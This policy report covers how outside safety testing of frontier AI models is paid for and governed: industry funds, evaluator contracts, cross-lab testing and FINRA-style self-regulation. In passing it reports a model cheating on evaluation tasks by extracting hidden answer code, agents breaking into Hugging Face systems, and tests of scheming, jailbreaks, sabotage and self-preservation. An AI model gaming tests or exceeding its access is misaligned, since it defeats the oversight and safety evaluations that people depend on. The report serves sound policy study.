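# Pooled industry funding and testing consortia for frontier AI models

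## How outside testing of frontier models is paid for today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the company that makes it is a frontier developer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release. They also let outside organisations test some of them, for instance to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or act against its operators' wishes. The developer whose model is being tested, philanthropists and governments pay for most of this outside testing. Pooled industry funding would add another source, with several developers paying for shared testing capacity through a voluntary fund, a self-regulatory body financed by its members, or fees collected by a public body.

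### What a test takes

An organisation that runs such tests, called a tester or third-party evaluator, needs skilled staff, computing power, access to the model that ordinary customers lack, and enough time before release for the results to matter. One well-documented case is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June by METR (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API, which lets a tester's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

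METR then gave the model a suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon", roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheated attempts were thrown out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. The result depended on how well METR's staff spotted the cheating and how they decided to count it, so more computing power would not have settled the matter. People who can make such judgements are scarce, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the companies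 under scrutiny often hire them away.

Secure access adds to the cost of testing. METR (2026) sorts what it learns from developers into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which confines information to a small internal silo. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, tried a more elaborate arrangement. It evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment meant to keep the test questions from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from AVERI. For this small model on a single chip, the encryption added less than 5% to the computing load, and the main expenses were legal agreements, code review and coordinating people, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

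Testers also have little time, because they usually see a model only when it is nearly finished. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, has proposed that outsiders also examine intermediate versions during training. According to MINT Research, this would run alongside training and so would not delay a release. It would require far more access than an API provides.

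An auditor has a wider job than a tester. It checks a developer's safety and security practices and the developer's claims about them, and it may test models as part of that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should set their own criteria instead of confirming those the company picked. Its framework has four levels of assurance. Kahn describes Level 1 as close to the limited-access testing that developers already commission, and Level 4 as strong enough to support an international treaty. Most current outside testing is therefore near Level 1, and higher levels will cost more per model.

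### Where the money comes from

The simplest arrangement is a direct contract, in which one developer chooses a tester, pays it and gives it access. Apollo Research works this way. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), states that clients generally pay fair market value, that the fee never depends on the result, and that Apollo takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. The policy treats client payment as the general rule until the field reaches a state in which other mechanisms "may be promising". In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and pointed to fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations.

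FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, accepts such fees but limits them. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies, and caps this income at 10% of its total revenue. To earn $1 million from developers, it therefore has to raise at least $9 million elsewhere. The cap also covers money from "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers", which might well include a pooled industry fund.

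METR accepts no payment from the companies whose models it evaluates, but it does accept free model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter and bill model use. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided these, and calls the free tokens "significant". AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts API credits from six companies, according to MINT Research. Credits are worth money to a tester that would otherwise buy them, so these policies reduce dependence on developers without ending it. Both organizations still need other funding for salaries.

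METR is funded mainly by philanthropy. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it turns down gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI, by contrast, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive staff of those companies. Kahn reported that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff for two years. That goal works out at $6.5 million a year, or about $460,000 per staff member with all other costs included. METR (2025) gave figures of the same order in its November 2025 progress report, estimating that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. One of these was a new programme of regular risk assessments with AI companies.

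Frontier developers can afford these sums far more easily than charities can. A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. A developer at that threshold could cover AVERI's whole yearly budget with 1.3% of its revenue, although AVERI began as a think tank and its budget is only a rough guide to what a full-time tester would spend. This difference in means is much of the reason people look to the industry for funding.

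Governments pay for some testing directly. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though Newsday reports that participation is voluntary for developers. A draft House bill from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on CAISI and a subtitle on independent verification. Public money also reaches private testers. METR counts the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

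Many organisations mix these sources. Epoch AI, a research institute that built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, is funded mostly by grants and donations but also has contracts with Google and a British government department.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that is likely to increase demand for outside auditors. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Both that article and The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describe the accord as voluntary.

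The text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, announce how it will introduce technical safety controls, and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (White House statement, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit has been done.

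Under this direct-contract model, each company hires its own auditor, and no money passes through a shared body. The Illinois law uses the same model, since it requires developers to commission their audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter rule about who may do the work, but the question is fair.

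On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors of its choosing, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors well chosen but argues that the agreements give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September, Altman had pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.

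### Four decisions that any payment scheme assigns

Any scheme for outside testing has to settle who pays, who chooses the tester, who decides what is tested, and who controls access and publication. These roles can fall to different parties. When METR tests a model, for example, the developer pays no fee but still holds most of the other powers.

A developer can control what outside testers publish even when it doesn't pay them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned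 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. AVERI also took no money for its work on the Gemini pilot, which ended with a confidential report to Google and no published score.

The developer can also choose what is examined. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators writing for METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed events from roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which was arguably the most important thing to know.

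Access matters even to testers who want nothing else from a developer. Of the 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. A tester that depends on access has reason to stay on good terms with the people who grant it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it offered companies the option of a silent exit, avoided inviting salient comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

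A common fund would change who commissions a test. Suppose Developer A is a month from releasing a model, which should be tested for whether it could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Under a direct contract, A would pick a tester and pay it $400,000. Under a common fund, A and four rivals would each have paid $2 million into a body with its own staff, and that body would commission the test.

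| Decision | Direct contract | Common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer A | All five developers, through the fund |
| Who chooses the tester | Developer A | The fund |
| Who decides what is tested | Developer A and the tester, in their contract | The fund, with the tester |
| Who controls access and publication | Developer A | Still Developer A, unless it has accepted the fund's rules in advance |

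Pooling alone does not change the last row. The model stays on A's computers whoever pays the tester, and A can limit access or insist on a non-disclosure agreement unless a contract or a law prevents it. The second and third rows depend on who runs the fund. If the five developers fill its board, they choose the tester together instead of separately, which may or may not be an improvement. The AI Safety Fund, to which several developers have contributed, is a small existing example of pooled funding. Critics of the idea include the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations.

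There are also ways to take the choice of tester away from the company under test without a pool. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, has raised both pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" as options. In the example, such a rule would leave A's $400,000 where it is and change only the second row. MINT Research reports that Brundage is more certain that some explicit policy is better than a drift towards auditees' money and weak standards, which is what he thinks happened in financial auditing.

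## A voluntary common fund that chooses and pays the testers

No common fund appears to commission pre-release tests of frontier models yet. But since 2023, several developers have pooled money through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, for research on how to test models.

### What the Forum's members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it does no lobbying and runs on its members' fees. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of members' representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one per company, and at least four of them lead policy or global affairs at their firms.

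Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company joining the Forum must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support third-party evaluations and commit to at least three years of financial support. Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed the White House accord, had no seat on the board at the end of 2025.

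The Forum's operating revenue is small. It was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had split the 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000. The $3 million is less than half the yearly budget AVERI set out to raise.

Members also pool information and methods. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a common scale for rating jailbreaks, reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily an attacker could discover and use the technique. The Forum still has to find out whether different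 assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. A common fund would need something like this scale to compare reports from several testers about several companies' models.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Forum's four founding companies and a group of philanthropists committed more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund. The philanthropic money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The launch notice, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives only the combined total, so it is unclear how much the companies committed.

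An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience. The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations and new techniques for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find harmful capabilities or outputs. The Forum also counted the fund towards its members' pledge, made at the White House earlier that year, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

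Meridian solicited the first grantees directly. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, the fund would support only research on deployed versions of models, so a tester could not use a grant to examine an unreleased model.

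The second round was an open competition covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Applications closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In June Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. It awarded a little over $5.2 million to 11 of more than 100 applicants in November 2025, ten months after the deadline. That pace is normal for research grants, but a body this slow could not test a model in the last weeks before release.

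The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists the titles of the 11 projects. Seven appear to build or run tests. SecureBio, for instance, is evaluating whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. The other four deal with monitoring, threat detection or the behaviour of groups of AI agents. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims.

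The announcement gives only a total for the round. If the 11 grants were equal, the seven testing projects received about $3.3 million. Adding the first round would bring funding for research on tests to roughly $7.3 million of the $9.2 million awarded. None of the money appears to have gone to testing models before release, given the rule about deployed models and the project titles.

The fund has already given pooled industry money to testers, because some of its grantees also test models for developers. One is FAR.AI, whose grant may count towards its cap on income from developers. Apollo Research refuses separate grants from organisations it evaluates, but it received one from a pool to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all contributed. A larger fund would raise the question, for every tester it paid, of whether a pool is distant enough from its contributors to satisfy such policies.

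The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, so the two rounds would leave at most $2.8 million. The remainder is probably smaller, since the executive director writes in the same report that more than $10 million has already been allocated. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. Since Meridian's departure, the fund's managers have answered to a board of the companies whose models the grantees study.

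### A benchmark and a trial

Two of the fund's grants produced benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring a model. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions with text and images about practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights assembled about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and, as of the end of 2025, was withholding them while reviewers considered whether publication would be dangerous. Benchmarks suit pooled funding because every developer can run them on every new model, whereas an examination of one company's model is directly useful mainly to that company.

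The Forum has also helped pay for a large experiment with real models, testing whether AI helps untrained people do advanced biology in a laboratory. Its partner was Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced the plan in June 2025.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

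In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

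Sharing the trial saved a lot of work, because three separate trials of this size would have needed 459 participants and each company would have had to pay for its own control group. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know how much that model helps, and the result does not show this because participants could switch freely among the three companies' models. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then all three companies had released newer models.

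Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the trial's design but gave them no authority over it. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication, so the funders had a say in whether the results were published.

The trial is limited evidence that pooled industry money can fund independent work. The researchers did reach one awkward conclusion, that strong scores on benchmarks, including the one the AI Safety Fund had paid for, may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. But the main result, that AI made no significant difference, was convenient for the companies behind the Forum, and a finding that embarrassed them would have been a harder test of the arrangement.

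### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a much larger fund that would pay for the testing itself. Santeri Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI, both organisations concerned with AI risk. They want to follow the example of the German inspection body TÜV, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 businessmen formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked the signs of fraud.

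The fund would work as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum brings its founding members together and supplies the first money, for instance by enlarging the AI Safety Fund.
2. Each developer contributes 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund grows with the industry. Philanthropists may add to it.
3. An independent non-profit administers the money and takes advice from industry and civil society.
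4. The fund sets eligibility rules for testers, such as a record in red-teaming and strong internal security. It also keeps a list of approved methods, which can change as the technology does.
5. The fund selects the tester and pays it. The developer gives the tester enough access to do the job, perhaps inside a secure sandbox or through encrypted analysis.
6. A tester that has worked with a single company for a set period rotates off, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must.
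7. Testers can report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The fifth step is the main one because it ends the direct commercial tie between a developer and its tester, but it leaves other ties in place. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still own shares in them, and that testers may hope to work for a company they are examining. Koivula and Tlaie want rules for the whole profession to deal with these conflicts of interest.

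Their precedent for the third step is Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian had announced that it was closing the month before they wrote, and the money passed to the Forum. An independent administrator for a larger fund would need enough income of its own to survive and a rule about who takes over if it fails, because otherwise the industry association is the obvious successor.

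A government body could also hold the money. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from several governments, companies and philanthropic funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, much more than the Forum's entire revenue for 2025. The project funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend, and does not commission tests of particular models. But OpenAI's contribution suggests that a developer will sometimes put a substantial sum into a pool that someone else controls.

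The seventh step is difficult for a voluntary fund. Suppose Developer A is a month from releasing its model, and the fund assigns a tester whom A considers too strict. A then offers only ordinary customer access and says its security team needs six weeks to arrange anything better. The fund can protest, publicise the dispute or expel A, but if it expels A, it loses A's contributions and any chance of testing the model.

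The fund would have a stronger position if each developer had signed, on joining, a contract fixing how early testers see a model, what access they get and who may publish the results. Koivula and Tlaie call for sufficient access and transparency standards but leave these terms open. They do suggest outside pressure that would make leaving costly. Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, and liability laws could make developers answerable for harm their systems cause. Insurers are unlikely to help much without the liability laws, since a company that expects to pay for little of the harm has little reason to insure against it.

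### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion a year. Multiplying by 0.0005 gives roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500 index. That range is also 20 to 100 times what each member would have paid the Forum in 2025 under an equal split.

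Capital spending has risen sharply since they wrote. Fortune reported four large companies' 2026 spending plans in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The same rate applied to those plans would produce the following contributions.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
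| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion | $370 million |

The $370 million total is an upper bound because the proposal charges only spending related to developing general-purpose AI, while the companies' spending plans include everything they build, such as Amazon's warehouses. Many of the new data centres will also serve cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. If only a tenth of the spending qualified, the fund would still receive $37 million a year, three times the AI Safety Fund's total since 2023.

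Someone would have to decide what counts as capital spending on general-purpose AI development, and the contributors have an interest in a narrow definition. Companies do not normally publish this figure, so the fund would have to rely on their own accounts or have an accountant check them.

The formula also fits some developers badly. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important frontier developers, rent much of their computing power from other companies, and rent is an operating cost. A charge on capital spending would therefore fall mainly on the owners of the data centres, and the two developers could pay very little. A fee based on revenue or on computing power used would reach them more directly.

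Even so, a shortage of skilled people would probably limit the fund more than money would. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per staff member, $37 million would support about 80 people and $370 million about 800. 800 people with the right skills probably aren't available, since testers already struggle to keep the staff they have. A fund of this size would have to spend its first years training people and building tools, and might not need the full 0.05% at the start.

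### Shared evaluator contracts

Several developers could also hire the same testers under a shared evaluator contract, with each developer paying for the tests of its own models instead of contributing to a common fund. The contract would set common terms for how much notice testers get before a release, what access they receive, how they protect secrets, what they may publish and perhaps what they charge.

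The most obvious saving is in negotiation. If five developers each want to use the same four testers, they have to negotiate up to 20 separate agreements. With one standard agreement, each of the nine organisations signs once. The saving could be significant, since legal agreements were among the main expenses of AVERI's pilot with Google.

Common terms could also settle access and publication, which a common fund alone leaves to the developer. A standard agreement could give every tester the right to publish its conclusions, subject only to the removal of confidential details, and a developer that wanted weaker terms would have to ask for an exception. The danger is that developers would agree only to what the most reluctant of them will accept, making it harder for testers to negotiate better terms with the more open companies. Each developer would also still hire and pay its own testers,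 so it could give its next job to whichever tester it found easiest to deal with. If the developers also agreed on what to pay, they would be competitors jointly setting a price, which raises a question of competition law.

There seems to be no public example of a full contract of this kind. The closest case is METR's assessment, run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents that the four companies use internally. It covered a single window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies use those models. That is much deeper access than the AI Safety Fund's rule on deployed models would have allowed its grantees.

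So one tester can examine four rivals at the same time for the same purpose. METR also stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld anything from publication that was important to its conclusions. But the pilot was voluntary, and the companies paid no fee. The silent exit and the lack of prominent comparisons may have helped bring in four competitors, but comparison is one of the main things a shared tester could offer the public.

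All six signatories to the White House accord have the same December deadline for hiring an auditor, which gives them an opportunity to agree on common terms. But OpenAI made its November agreements on its own, and the other companies could well do the same.

### Developers testing each other's models

Developers can also pool staff and tests instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards to allow the testing, and both published their results that August.

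OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than OpenAI's o3, the best of its own models on this test. In one exercise a model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it, and both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly.
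- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario they turned out to be about level with o3 once OpenAI had corrected for mistakes by its automatic grader.
- **Made-up facts.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more.
- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

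Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test how GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini handled misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared to be seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. Because o4-mini is a reasoning model, the misuse tests don't fully support VentureBeat's summary of the two sets of results, which was that reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models.

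OpenAI found that a few of Anthropic's tests in the exchange covered subjects outside its usual range, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and it accepted that Anthropic had identified areas where OpenAI's models needed to improve. A rival's tests are valuable because a company's own staff tend to look for the problems they already know about. OpenAI also found the tests fairly easy to run, though it thought more standardised tools would make the next round easier. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that such collaboration matters more now that AI has reached a "consequential" stage, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports.

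For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human red-teamers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, so it expected the Claude models to do well. Any shared suite of tests would have the same problem, because a test built against one company's model can make other companies' models look better than they are. A common fund therefore could not simply collect the developers' existing tests and rank models by the scores. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

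The exercise also came too late to influence a release, because all the models were already public and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. Developers may be reluctant to let a competitor test a model before release, because the competitor would see what is coming. It is easier to give access to an outside tester bound by a confidentiality agreement, which is one reason why a common fund would hire testers instead of asking its members to test each other's models.

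## A self-regulatory body paid for by its members

A voluntary fund can do little about a member that withholds its model. In 2026 several proposals borrowed a stronger arrangement from US finance, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). This is a private body that makes binding rules for the firms that pay for it, under the supervision of a federal agency. The usual template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

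### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation that, by its own description, writes rules for its member firms, examines them, registers their staff, and enforces both federal securities law and its own rules. Brokers have little choice about joining. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expulsion from FINRA may amount to exclusion from the securities industry. Members therefore pay the fees and follow the rules even when they dislike them.

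The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026) notes that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

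FINRA's board has 22 seats: 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. The public governors hold half the seats, so they need at least one other vote to win a contested decision. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, the split FINRA reported in September 2024, when the board had 23 seats. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows for up to 25 members, and any extra seats would go to the public.

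Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot take every seat. The board appoints the other governors, including the public ones, from candidates its own nominating committee proposes. FINRA lists a former finance chief of the broker Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley among its public governors. "Public" means only that a governor has no current business ties to the industry. A similar body for AI would probably need an equally loose definition, because so many people with the relevant knowledge have worked for a developer.

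### The case for an AI version

Supporters argue that an SRO would know more than a government agency and act faster. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) holds that frontier AI is "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy". People from the industry can draft workable rules sooner than officials who first have to learn the subject, and compulsory membership stops developers from leaving to avoid the rules.

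Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but a private body could pay it, and with industry funding the body would not depend on Congress for its budget. He slightly overstates his case when he adds that Congress has never given an ordinary regulator the features that make self-regulatory organizations attractive. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges the banks for its costs and sets its own pay scales, although it pays far less than $1 million.

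Thomas also expects an SRO to be more independent of the White House. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board of a private non-profit.

Developers mostly want predictability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A company facing that prospect may well prefer rules it helped to write.

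Thomas thinks the members would even want strict enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others, and those that can comply easily will want their rivals held to it. That seems right for many rules, but the argument fails for a rule that burdens all members about equally, such as a longer testing period before every release, and this is the kind of rule testers most need.

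### Who would test the models

The best-known proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It calls for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and "substantial" funding, mostly from industry. The money would pay for technical staff and the computing power needed for large-scale tests.

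The body would classify models as frontier based on their benchmark scores, regardless of where they were developed or whether anyone can download them. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Developers would share each frontier model for up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that bear on national security. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.

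At first the body would consult the developers when designing its tests. Hassabis wants it to build up its own held-out tests later, which the developers would never have seen and so could not train a model to pass. He suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter.

Sharing would also be voluntary at first. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. If the developers had a say, they could keep the scheme voluntary for years by finding fault with the tests. Until the law changed, the body would have no more power over a reluctant member than the voluntary fund has.

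Google had published its own plan three weeks earlier, and the two plans differ despite their common origin. Google's proposed frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, would not test models at first. Instead, each developer would hire an established professional audit firm for a yearly "procedural" audit of whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes these audits as voluntary.

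The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a new model, the developer would attest that it had applied appropriate testing standards. Developers might also have to submit the models themselves to outside auditors, but only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

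So Google would pool the money for writing standards but still have each developer contract directly with its auditor. A procedural audit can show that a company ignored its own promises, but not that those promises were weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more than this, because it wants auditors to set their own criteria. The American Medical Association is also a weaker precedent than others on Google's list, since state boards, not the association, license doctors.

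Thomas would have the SRO do the testing itself. One group of staff would design the tests, and a separate enforcement group would run them and audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. The rules would apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which neither a pre-release review nor the AI Safety Fund's grants would cover.

At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year per engineer, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year in pay alone, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. He would raise the money by charging the companies that supply computing power.

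### Who would run the body

Hassabis told Axios that he wants a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Thomas thinks governors need judgement and experience of adversarial oversight more than scientific distinction, since the board would approve rules and hear disputes while the staff did the technical work. He is probably right about a board with those duties.

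His design gives independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors. A new governor would need the support of a majority of each group, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

The rule that both sides must approve a candidate should produce governors whom developers respect, as Thomas intends, but it also lets the industry keep out a well-qualified critic without giving a reason.

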